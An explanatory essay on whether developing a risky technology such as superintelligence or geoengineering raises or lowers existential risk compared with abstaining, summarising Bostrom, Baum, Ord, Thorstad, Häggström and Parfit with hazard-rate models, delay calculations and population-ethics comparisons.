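# Developing a Technology or Abstaining: Comparing Existential Risk for the Sake of Future Generations

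## The choice and the terms needed to describe it

Some technologies could destroy humanity but could also protect it from other threats to its survival. People who study existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, ask whether developing such a technology makes that outcome more or less likely than abstaining. Examples include artificial intelligence, engineered microbes, microscopic self-replicating machines and methods of cooling the planet.

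An estimate of the risk from developing a technology is of little use without an estimate of the risk from abstaining. For example, a laboratory might be able to build a device that has a 2% chance of killing everyone when someone first switches it on but, if it works, ends most of the other dangers to human survival, such as engineered plagues and nuclear war. If those dangers have a 10% chance of killing everyone over the coming century, and nothing else would remove them, abstaining is the larger risk for that century, whereas if they have a 0.1% chance, it is the smaller one.

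*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) calls this sort of choice a "great downside dilemma". Civilisation must decide whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it turned out well and might end civilisation if it did not. Baum first describes a game of Russian roulette with a million-dollar prize, which he guesses most of his readers would refuse to play. He then supposes that the player is broke and chronically ill, cannot afford the cure and may have few years left. Refusing no longer looks obviously right, even though the revolver still has one bullet in six chambers.

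In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human being) to roulette and compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery brings a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, many more years of life. The two writers disagree less than their comparisons suggest, because in both the choice depends on the condition of the person who declines. Roulette misleads only if the player is well and comfortable and so loses nothing by declining. Bostrom argues that humanity has no such safe option and must choose between risky paths.

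The heart patient comparison is also biased, though, because the patient will die within months unless he acts. It suits Bostrom's 2026 paper, which considers only people alive now, all of whom will die fairly soon if medicine stays as it is. Humanity as a whole has no such known deadline. Bostrom lists the 170,000 deaths that occur every day among the drawbacks of forgoing superintelligence, but hardly any of them affect whether humanity survives.

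### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where he calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss of potential must be permanent, he excludes global horrors from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a decade of Nazi-style rule over much of the world. He gives lost potential so much weight because the future could hold so many people, which is the basis of what he calls the astronomical waste argument.

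In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom kept the two halves of the definition and divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- **Human extinction.** Intelligent life from Earth comes to a premature end.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives for a long time but never gets beyond a technological level far below what is possible.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches technological maturity, a level close to the limit of what is possible, but in a way that is bad beyond repair.
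- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity in good order and then ruins its prospects, or loses them, for good.

The 2002 paper has an earlier version of the scheme, with more colourful names, and its scenarios illustrate the classes. Someone might release self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere, which would be extinction. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach, and never recover, which would be stagnation. A small group in control of the first superintelligence might impose its own peculiar values on everyone who comes after, which would be a flawed realisation even if the technology worked exactly as the group wished.

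Permanent stagnation is the class of existential catastrophe that matters most for abstention. If humanity gave up all advanced technology for ever and lived in modest comfort at the level of 1800, that would be an existential catastrophe by this definition, even though nobody had died in a disaster. Bostrom accepts this consequence, writing that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so there is no chance of avoiding one without technology.

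Bostrom's result follows from his definition, not from a forecast, and it applies only to giving up technology in general, for all time. A society that renounces one dangerous technology loses most of its potential only if that technology turns out to be indispensable to a good future. If it renounces the technology for fifty years and can still change its mind, it loses nothing permanently. The worrying case is a society that can no longer change its mind. Bostrom describes one version, in which a world government hostile to progress uses advanced surveillance to protect itself from revolt. He thought stagnation much less likely than extinction, and saw reason to look at it more closely only if technological and economic development slowed down substantially, which large-scale abstention could cause.

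*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds that writers more often use the term in a narrower sense, to mean only human extinction. It cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which spoke of threats to the existence of "our entire species". The choice of definition can decide whether developing a technology or abstaining seems safer. Two people might agree that developing a technology carries a 5% chance of extinction, that abstaining carries a 1% chance, and that abstaining would almost certainly hold humanity at its present level for ever. If one counts only extinction and the other also counts stagnation, the first will find abstaining safer and the second will find it far more dangerous. No further evidence about the technology would settle their disagreement.

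An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period. This probability must be based on what people know when they decide. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now understand why it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who went ahead could not yet rule it out.

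### Adding up risk over time

The device in the opening example poses a risk only on the day someone switches it on, while nuclear war poses a risk every year. Comparing the two requires a way to add up the risk of nuclear war over the years.

The basic quantity is the hazard rate: the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. Adding the hazard rate up over a period (integrating it, if it varies) gives the cumulative risk for that period. If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the probability of surviving until time $T$ is

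$$S(T) = e^{-H(T)}, \qquad H(T) = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt .$$

Suppose the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, a round number rather than an estimate. Over 100 years the cumulative risk is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the survival probability is $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%. Over 1,000 years the cumulative risk is 1, and the survival probability is still $e^{-1}$, about 37%. Over 2,000 years the cumulative risk is 2, so cumulative risk in this sense is not a probability.

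No constant hazard rate, however low, lets humanity last for ever, because the yearly risks add up without limit. If the rate falls fast enough, their sum stays finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the sum over all future time is about 0.14, which gives humanity roughly an 87% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. A forecast of this year's risk is therefore a poor guide to long-run survival, which depends more on how the rate changes afterwards.

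In a decision about a particular technology, the relevant hazard is usually the background risk, the existential risk humanity faces from everything else. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the 2% device reduces humanity's chance of survival about as much as twenty years of background risk.

### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, while a step risk comes from passing from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the terms to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Toby Ord calls a step risk a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020). For a patient with heart disease, the disease is a state risk that every week of waiting adds to, and surgery is a transition risk taken once.

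Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk to humanity. Bostrom puts collisions with bodies a kilometre or more across at about one every half a million years, a chance of roughly 0.0002% a year. The annual risk of human extinction is lower, since extinction would probably take a larger body. The total risk grows with each year that humanity has no means of deflecting asteroids. The launch of a superintelligence is the usual example of a transition risk. The danger begins when the change begins, and a launch that takes ten years need not be ten times as dangerous as one that takes one year. According to the EA Forum page, there is some reason to end any state risk as soon as possible, but no general presumption in favour of haste or delay with transition risks.

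The same page also matches state risks with natural dangers and transition risks with man-made ones. Since most existential risk appears to be man-made, it concludes that most of the risk comes from transitions. The match is too loose to support that conclusion. People built the nuclear arsenals, but the risk of an accidental war is a state risk, because it accumulates every year those weapons stay on alert.

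A new technology can also create a lasting danger, and geoengineering is one example. The plan would cool the Earth by putting particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. Baum explains that the particles fall out in about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would quickly rise again and harm a population that was already in trouble. Baum thinks this double catastrophe could end in human extinction. The danger would last as long as the world depended on the injections, not just during the first one, so adopting the plan would replace one state risk, severe warming, with another.

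Much of the disagreement about timing comes down to the relative size of state and transition risks. Those who think state risk is small will be in less of a hurry, and Bostrom's change of view illustrates this. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it would help with other risks, above all by shortening the vulnerable period between the first dangerous nanomachines and a working defence against them. By 2014 he was less keen on fast progress in computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, attributes this largely to his judgement that the state risks of a world without advanced AI are low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. The two positions are not flatly inconsistent, since much of the earlier argument concerned which technology should come first.

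### Develop now, develop later, never develop

Baum's dilemma has two options, using the technology or living without it. The heart patient has a third option, waiting for a better surgeon. Bostrom's 2026 paper also begins with two options, launching at once or never launching, but then drops this choice as unrealistic because a delay might give researchers time to make the launch safer.

Developing now means taking the transition risk at its present level. If the technology works, the background risk it can remove starts to fall immediately. Developing later means living with the full background risk in the meantime, in the hope that the transition risk falls by more than the risk added by waiting. It may not, if nobody uses the time well or if research makes too little progress. Never developing avoids the transition risk but leaves humanity with the background risk unless something else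 reduces it. If the technology is essential to a good future, never developing it also amounts to permanent stagnation.

People often defend one of these options with an argument that only defeats another. If a launch today would be very dangerous, that is a reason not to launch today, but it is a reason to abstain for ever only if the danger will stay as high. Similarly, a constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity, which is a reason not to abstain for ever but doesn't help in choosing between launching this decade and launching next century. It can also be hard to tell which option someone favours. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty with no end date. As Bostrom points out, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what would presumably be a very long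 delay, though their position is easy to mistake for a case for never building it.

For particular people, delaying a technology may be no different from abstaining permanently, since the delay may outlast their lives. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth arrival of the technology eighty years later would be a major existential risk. He left open whether "desirable" should be defined that way. His 2026 paper counts only the interests of existing people, which largely explains why it favours short delays.

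A technology can exist for some time before anyone puts it to full use, so choosing to develop it leaves a further choice about when to deploy it. Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause depends on the developer keeping control of the technology, and Bostrom warned in 2002 that once many parties share a secret, it becomes extremely hard to stop it spreading further. Abstention has the same weakness. If one laboratory abstains for good and another goes ahead ten years later, humanity has still developed the technology, only later.

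## How counting future people changes the question

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone would agree that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

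Parfit's conclusion depends on counting future people. With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes about 7.9 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 80 million, so he would be wrong if only deaths counted. But the survivors could rebuild, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Even a population of one billion, with each person living for a century, would total $10^{16}$ people over that time, more than a million times as many as are alive today. Killing the last 80 million people would prevent all of those lives.

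The same reasoning applies to a dangerous technology if four premises hold:

1. Future people count. A good life has as much value in a million years as it has now, even if our choice decides whether the person who lives it ever exists.
2. There could be vastly more future people than people now alive, and their lives would on the whole be worth living.
3. An existential catastrophe would remove nearly all of that value, while a delay in reaching a good future would remove very little.
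4. Developing the technology, or abstaining, changes the probability of an existential catastrophe by more than a minute amount.

The technology's effect on existential risk therefore outweighs both its effect on when a good future arrives and its benefits to people alive today. Someone who accepts the argument can almost entirely ignore cures, profits and convenience and ask only which choice makes a catastrophe less likely. Several views about the moral standing of future people reject the first premise. The other premises depend mostly on facts and arithmetic. The second must be stronger than it looks, because the argument requires the *expected* number of future people to be vast, after allowing for the chance that humanity dies out early anyway.

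### What a year of delay costs

The arithmetic for the third premise comes from Bostrom's 2003 astronomical waste argument. The argument begins as a case for haste, because stars are burning fuel that a more advanced civilisation could use to support life. Humanity therefore loses enormous resources every year until it spreads through space. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time, and every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, he calculated, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second.

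Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than faster technological progress, even though those numbers seem to make faster progress more valuable than almost anything else. With $10^{23}$ people living in each century, a civilisation that lasted a billion years would contain $10^{30}$ people. A year's delay loses $10^{21}$ of them. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses $10^{28}$ on average, which is ten million times as many. Bostrom therefore concluded that a utilitarian's practical rule should be "Minimize existential risk!" and that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

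The size of the population cancels out of this comparison, because ten times as many people per star would make both losses ten times as large. How long a delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk depends on how long the future lasts, which is much easier to estimate than how many people will live in it.

Suppose that humanity has a probability $P$ of reaching a good future, which would last $T$ years if it began now, and that a delay of $D$ years would raise this probability by $\Delta$. The delay loses a fraction $D/T$ of the future, so it is worth accepting if

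$$(P+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right) > P, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad \Delta > P\,\frac{D}{T}.$$

Since $P$ cannot be more than 1, a risk reduction of about $D/T$ is always enough. If $D$ is one year and $T$ is a billion years, that is a reduction of about one in a billion.

| Length of the usable future | Risk reduction that makes up for one year of delay | Delay that one percentage point makes up for |
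|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| 5 billion years | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |

Later estimates from cosmology support the bottom of the table. The universe's expansion is accelerating, and galaxies keep passing beyond the event horizon, the greatest distance that light leaving now could ever cover. No spacecraft could reach a galaxy beyond it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this limit leaves about 20 billion galaxies within reach of a spacefaring civilisation, or 5% of those now visible from Earth.

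The exchange rate depends on the share of those galaxies that becomes unreachable each year. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts it at "about one part in five billion", or roughly four galaxies a year. Bostrom's figure of a billion years was therefore cautious by a factor of about five. Stars also burn down while humanity waits, but this takes billions of years, so it does not change the conclusion. The argument also does not depend on settling other galaxies. If humanity never leaves the Earth and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, a year's delay still loses about a billionth of the future.

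The exchange rate does not justify waiting ten million years, because it measures only the time lost and assumes that humanity is safe in the meantime. At a background risk of just 0.1% per century, the cumulative risk over ten million years would be 100, and the probability of surviving that long would be $e^{-100}$, which is practically zero. So delay can matter a great deal to someone who counts future people, but almost entirely because of its effect on the risk.

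Benefits to people now alive shrink in the same way, though here the size of the future population does matter. On the $10^{16}$ estimate, which allows for no one beyond Earth, reducing existential risk by one in a million would be worth more than a technology that doubled the value of every life now being lived. Here the argument departs furthest from ordinary policy, which gives great weight to medicines and incomes and very little to one chance in a million.

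### Counting only people alive now

In 2003 Bostrom also considered what would follow without the first premise. For someone who cares only about existing people, he wrote, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would make it a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it would no longer outweigh every other concern. But some of these people might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of a vastly more advanced civilisation, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. If those benefits were great enough, someone who cared only about existing people would want the technology soon, before those people died of old age.

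Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence turns this remark into a set of models. The simplest compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. If superintelligence succeeded and medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, the yearly chance of death would fall to about 0.07%, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

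$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The general version allows for quality of life. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of a year of life in each period. Launching is then better for existing people, by this measure, if

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to nearly 99%. The limit is high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, with no change in quality of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

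This is the heart patient's reasoning, but the limit is different for people who count future generations. If launching and abstaining could each lead to an equally good and lasting future, the highest acceptable risk from launching is the risk from abstaining. That limit might be 10% or 1%, and it could come near 97% only if humanity were almost certain to be ruined without the technology.

Bostrom then lets the launch wait while researchers make it safer. In his basic version the danger starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a constant rate $r$, so that a launch after $t$ years has a probability $p_0e^{-rt}$ of killing everyone. Each year of waiting lowers that danger, but some of the people who hoped to benefit die in the meantime. Expected life-years are highest when the danger has fallen to

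$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If it is already below that level, the best time to launch is now. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay for existing people | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished. If safety didn't improve at all, launching immediately would be best even at a 95% risk, because that is below the 97% limit.

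The case for launching soon rests almost entirely on the death rate $m_0$, which is 2.5% a year for existing people. To count the survival of humanity instead, we can replace $m_0$ with the background existential risk. Suppose that this is 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would end it. If the risk of launching starts at the same 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from about nine years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to just under 1%. The technology and the rate of safety progress are the same in both calculations, so the longer delay comes entirely from counting humanity's survival rather than that of existing people.

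Bostrom does not make this calculation and leaves the impersonal analysis to future work. In the online discussion of the paper, he said he had planned to include it but left it out to avoid making the text even longer, and that it might never get done.

The paper's later models treat research more realistically. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a complete system exists, because researchers can then test it and use its abilities in their own work. In his scenarios, the fastest progress lasts weeks or months, good progress continues for about another year, and then returns diminish. This is why a pause of a few months or years between the capability's arrival and full deployment is so often best in his models. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would make much longer waits worthwhile for people with low discount rates, because they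 would no longer face death within decades.

### The dispute over the 2026 paper

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper, partly because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to persuade people to take existential risk seriously. Häggström calls the sentence that restricts the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present a case for rushing ahead and then, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which analysis he publishes now and which he postpones, particularly when a badly timed superintelligence might prevent the postponed one from appearing.

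The charge is partly fair. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also sums it up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and offers this as a possible practical implication. A busy official is more likely to remember that slogan than the caveat about policy.

Häggström also objects to counting people's well-being when what they want may be something else. Many people, himself included, want humanity to continue after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. This is a guess, since he cites no survey, but Bostrom has none either. The 97% figure assumes that people would take any gamble that lengthens their lives on average. Bostrom does show that the best delay is longer if people are reluctant to gamble with their remaining years,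 but the effect is moderate at the degree of reluctance he takes from health economics.

Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never raises the matter of consent, an omission he finds elitist. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, may be too much to ask. But he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

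Bostrom replied to similar criticisms in the online discussion. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better, more complicated view and so deserved a separate analysis. He also argued that governments act on still narrower concerns, caring rather little about foreigners and hardly at all about people who might live thousands of years from now. His earlier papers counted all future people equally, which is even further from how governments decide, and he asked whether his critics would condemn those papers too.

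His critics answered that giving future people less weight than living people is very different from giving them none. Governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and few voters would be indifferent to human extinction even if everyone now alive died content. This reply weakens the results more than it may seem to, because a small concern for the future changes them a great deal. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the 10% row of the table above, that sacrifice would allow a delay of nearly 20 years instead of nine and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

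Another reader noticed an odd consequence of adding up life-years. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk figure could stand for the share of humanity that dies in the launch. In that case, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% 1,400 years each would be better under the model than no launch, since the average would be 42 years, two more than without it. Few people would call that a good outcome for those now alive. Parfit's comparison also applies here. If only existing lives count, killing 97% of people is little different from killing all of them, but for someone who counts future generations, nearly everything depends on whether that 3% survive and recover.

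### If the risk never falls

The exchange rate of ten million years assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it avoids this catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that one should maximise expected value. He argues against combining two beliefs that are often held together: that existential risk is very high this century, and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. Ord, for example, puts the risk by 2100 at one in six.

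Thorstad begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century has the same value $v$, and in every century the probability of extinction is $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

With a risk of 0.1% per century, the expected future is worth 999 centuries. With a risk of 20%, it is worth only four.

Now suppose that someone removes this century's risk completely but cannot change the risk in later centuries. The expected value rises to $v/r$, and the gain is

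$$\frac{v}{r}-v\,\frac{1-r}{r}=v.$$

In this model, eliminating this century's risk is worth one century, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk makes it more likely that humanity needs saving this century, but it also shortens the future that would be saved, and the two effects cancel exactly. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century. That is very valuable by ordinary standards, but no longer beyond comparison with reducing poverty or curing diseases.

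The model also changes how long a delay a reduction in risk can justify. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about 450 years. By the earlier formula, reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of four or five years instead of ten million. Whether a technology should arrive this decade or next would again depend partly on its ordinary benefits.

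One objection is that later centuries may be worth far more than this one, so Thorstad tries several kinds of growth. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at a 20% risk and 50 centuries at a 0.2% risk. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. If it grows with the cube of time, which might describe a civilisation expanding through space in every direction, the gain at a 20% risk is still only about 60 centuries. Growth adds most to the value of the cut when the risk is low, because if risk is high and lasting, humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to see much of the growth.

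*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, reaches a result parallel to Thorstad's, but about how much prevention people will choose rather than how much it is worth. In its model, people care about their descendants, so the prospect of their own deaths need not make them discount the future more, because their children will live on. Extinction would kill their children too, so a higher risk of it makes people discount the future more heavily and invest less in preventing it. A society could underinvest in this way even if prevention were worth far more than it cost, which is why the paper calls for binding treaties on weapons and international coordination on AI safety.

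However, Thorstad's limit of one century applies only to actions that leave later risk unchanged, and some of the technologies at issue might lower it permanently. The device from the opening of the first section has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If it also cut the risk in every later century from 20% to 2%, it would raise the expected value of the future from four centuries to about 48, even after allowing for the chance of disaster at the start. Thorstad, writing about lasting reductions in general, finds that a 90% cut in the risk of every century would be worth 45 centuries. He regards that as modest for such an optimistic assumption, and it is tiny compared with a billion years, but it is large enough to settle a choice between developing the device and abstaining.

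### The time of perils

The stakes become vast again if the present danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. If so, saving humanity this century would give it a good chance of reaching the long safe period that follows.

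Thorstad models this as $N$ centuries at a high risk $r$, followed by a much lower risk $r_l$ for ever. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

$$f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f r(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}.$$

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, and it can never exceed $v$. Any astronomical value has to come from the part after it, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future. His results for a 10% cut in a risk of 20% per century, measured in centuries like the present one, include these:

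| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second is so unlikely to survive the year that they would do better to enjoy the days they have.

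Humanity would have a good chance of lasting a billion years only if the later risk were below about one in ten million per century, far lower than any in the table. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a steep fall and finds none of them good enough.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the identifiable improvements are too small. If nations united under a government that acted for all of humanity, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5% of the world's people, which already has a twentieth of humanity to protect. The factor would be below seven for India and China, which each have more than 15%. He considers even a twentyfold gain orders of magnitude short of what the hypothesis requires.

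The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more developed argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk begins to fall. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas engineered diseases and rogue AI would come from technological progress. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a method of deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to deflect them towards it. The model also describes what an ideally prudent society would spend, while real governments have good reason to leave the expense to others. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since replied with a revised model.

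Settling other planets may also do less to make humanity safer than many people expect. Thorstad agrees that it would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would have little difficulty taking over a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safe from one another, but they are millennia away, and humanity would be unlikely to survive that long if the risk were 20% per century.

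These are good reasons not to be confident in a time of perils, but much weaker reasons to ignore the possibility, since an expected value has to include unlikely outcomes. The bottom left entry in the table assumes two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%. Someone who gave that scenario a probability of only 1%, and otherwise expected a constant risk of 20%, would value the action at about 1.7 centuries instead of 0.1. If the later period were even safer, a still smaller probability would be enough to dominate the sum. To argue that the stakes are ordinary, Thorstad would have to show that a lasting fall in risk is extremely improbable, and doubting particular explanations is not enough to do that. However, this defence makes the case for putting existential risk first depend on a small chance of an enormous future, and some philosophers distrust any argument of that form.

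The assumption of constant high risk needs a defence as well. Humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, which would have been almost impossible at a risk of 20% per century, so if the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently. It might stay high, because new technologies will keep creating dangers. But it might also fall as people learn to control dangerous technologies or build defences against them. The historical record does not make a permanent rise much more likely than a temporary one.

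Thorstad also leaves out the explanation that matters most for a decision about AI. Bostrom suggests that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but says the question is too large for his paper. If Bostrom is right, the technology that many pessimists fear most is also the most likely to reduce the risk, and abstaining from it could prolong the dangerous period. If he is wrong, developing the technology adds to the danger this century without making later centuries safer.

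## Which views about future people support the change

The argument for putting existential risk first began from the premise that future people count. This premise combines a concern that future people fare well if they exist with a concern that they exist at all. Someone with only the first concern would refuse to leave a poisoned river to later generations, but would not mind if there were no later generations.

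In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines a case that separates the two concerns. People discover a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. No later generation suffers, so the only reason to object comes from the second concern, on which the end of humanity is a loss to the future. Parfit thought this outcome would probably be very much worse than one in which humanity continued, but he admitted that the opposite view isn't obviously mistaken, because it is natural to doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

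### A risky technology or a poor but safe future

Suppose humanity must choose between a risky technology and a permanent ban. The technology may cause painless extinction. If it works, everyone in later generations will have a life worth 80, on a scale where a life above zero is worth living. Under the ban, humanity is sure to survive, but later generations will be poor, with lives worth only 30. The number of people is the same in both futures, and there are no other risks.

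Wanting future people to fare well if they exist is a reason to oppose the ban, which is certain to produce poor people, but it is no reason to oppose extinction. Wanting there to be future people is a reason to support the ban.

The total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, includes both concerns. On this view, the technology is better if its extinction risk is below 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%. The ban is certain to be an existential catastrophe, because it permanently destroys more than half of what humanity could have had. But the ban would still be better than a technology with a 70% risk of extinction. Existential risk is the deciding question on the total view, but comparing the probabilities of two catastrophes isn't enough when one is much worse than the other.

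Many philosophers dislike a consequence of the total view that Parfit named the repugnant conclusion: a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. Critical-level views can avoid it by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of each life before adding. A life below the critical level then makes the world worse, even if it is worth living for the person who has it. This changes the result of the test:

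| View | Value of each life if the technology works | Value of each life under the ban | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 80 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Critical level of 20 | 60 | 10 | 83% |
| Critical level of 40 | 40 | −10 | any |

With a critical level of 40, even certain extinction is better than the ban. On a critical-level view, extinction is therefore an enormous loss only if future lives are good enough, and the danger of permanent stagnation counts for much more than it does on the total view.

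Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that these sums also include animals. Populations of wild land vertebrates have declined by an average of 28% in about forty years. If their lives are worth living, that loss counts against human survival on the total view. But humanity may also be the only species able to protect other life when the brightening Sun threatens it in about a billion years. On a critical-level view, most animals' lives probably fall below the critical level, so the decline would count as an improvement. Neither view guarantees that humanity's future is good on balance.

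### Why it matters who the future people are

Person-affecting views start from the idea that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone" (*The Nonidentity Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On the narrow version, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but people who never exist lose nothing. This makes existential risk one of several dangers to living people, to be weighed against disease and old age, as in Bostrom's 2026 calculations.

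The narrow view has trouble even with people who will exist, because of the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, argues that who exists depends on when people conceive. In his later paper, a woman called Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has a life well worth living and would never have existed otherwise, so her choice is not worse for that child.

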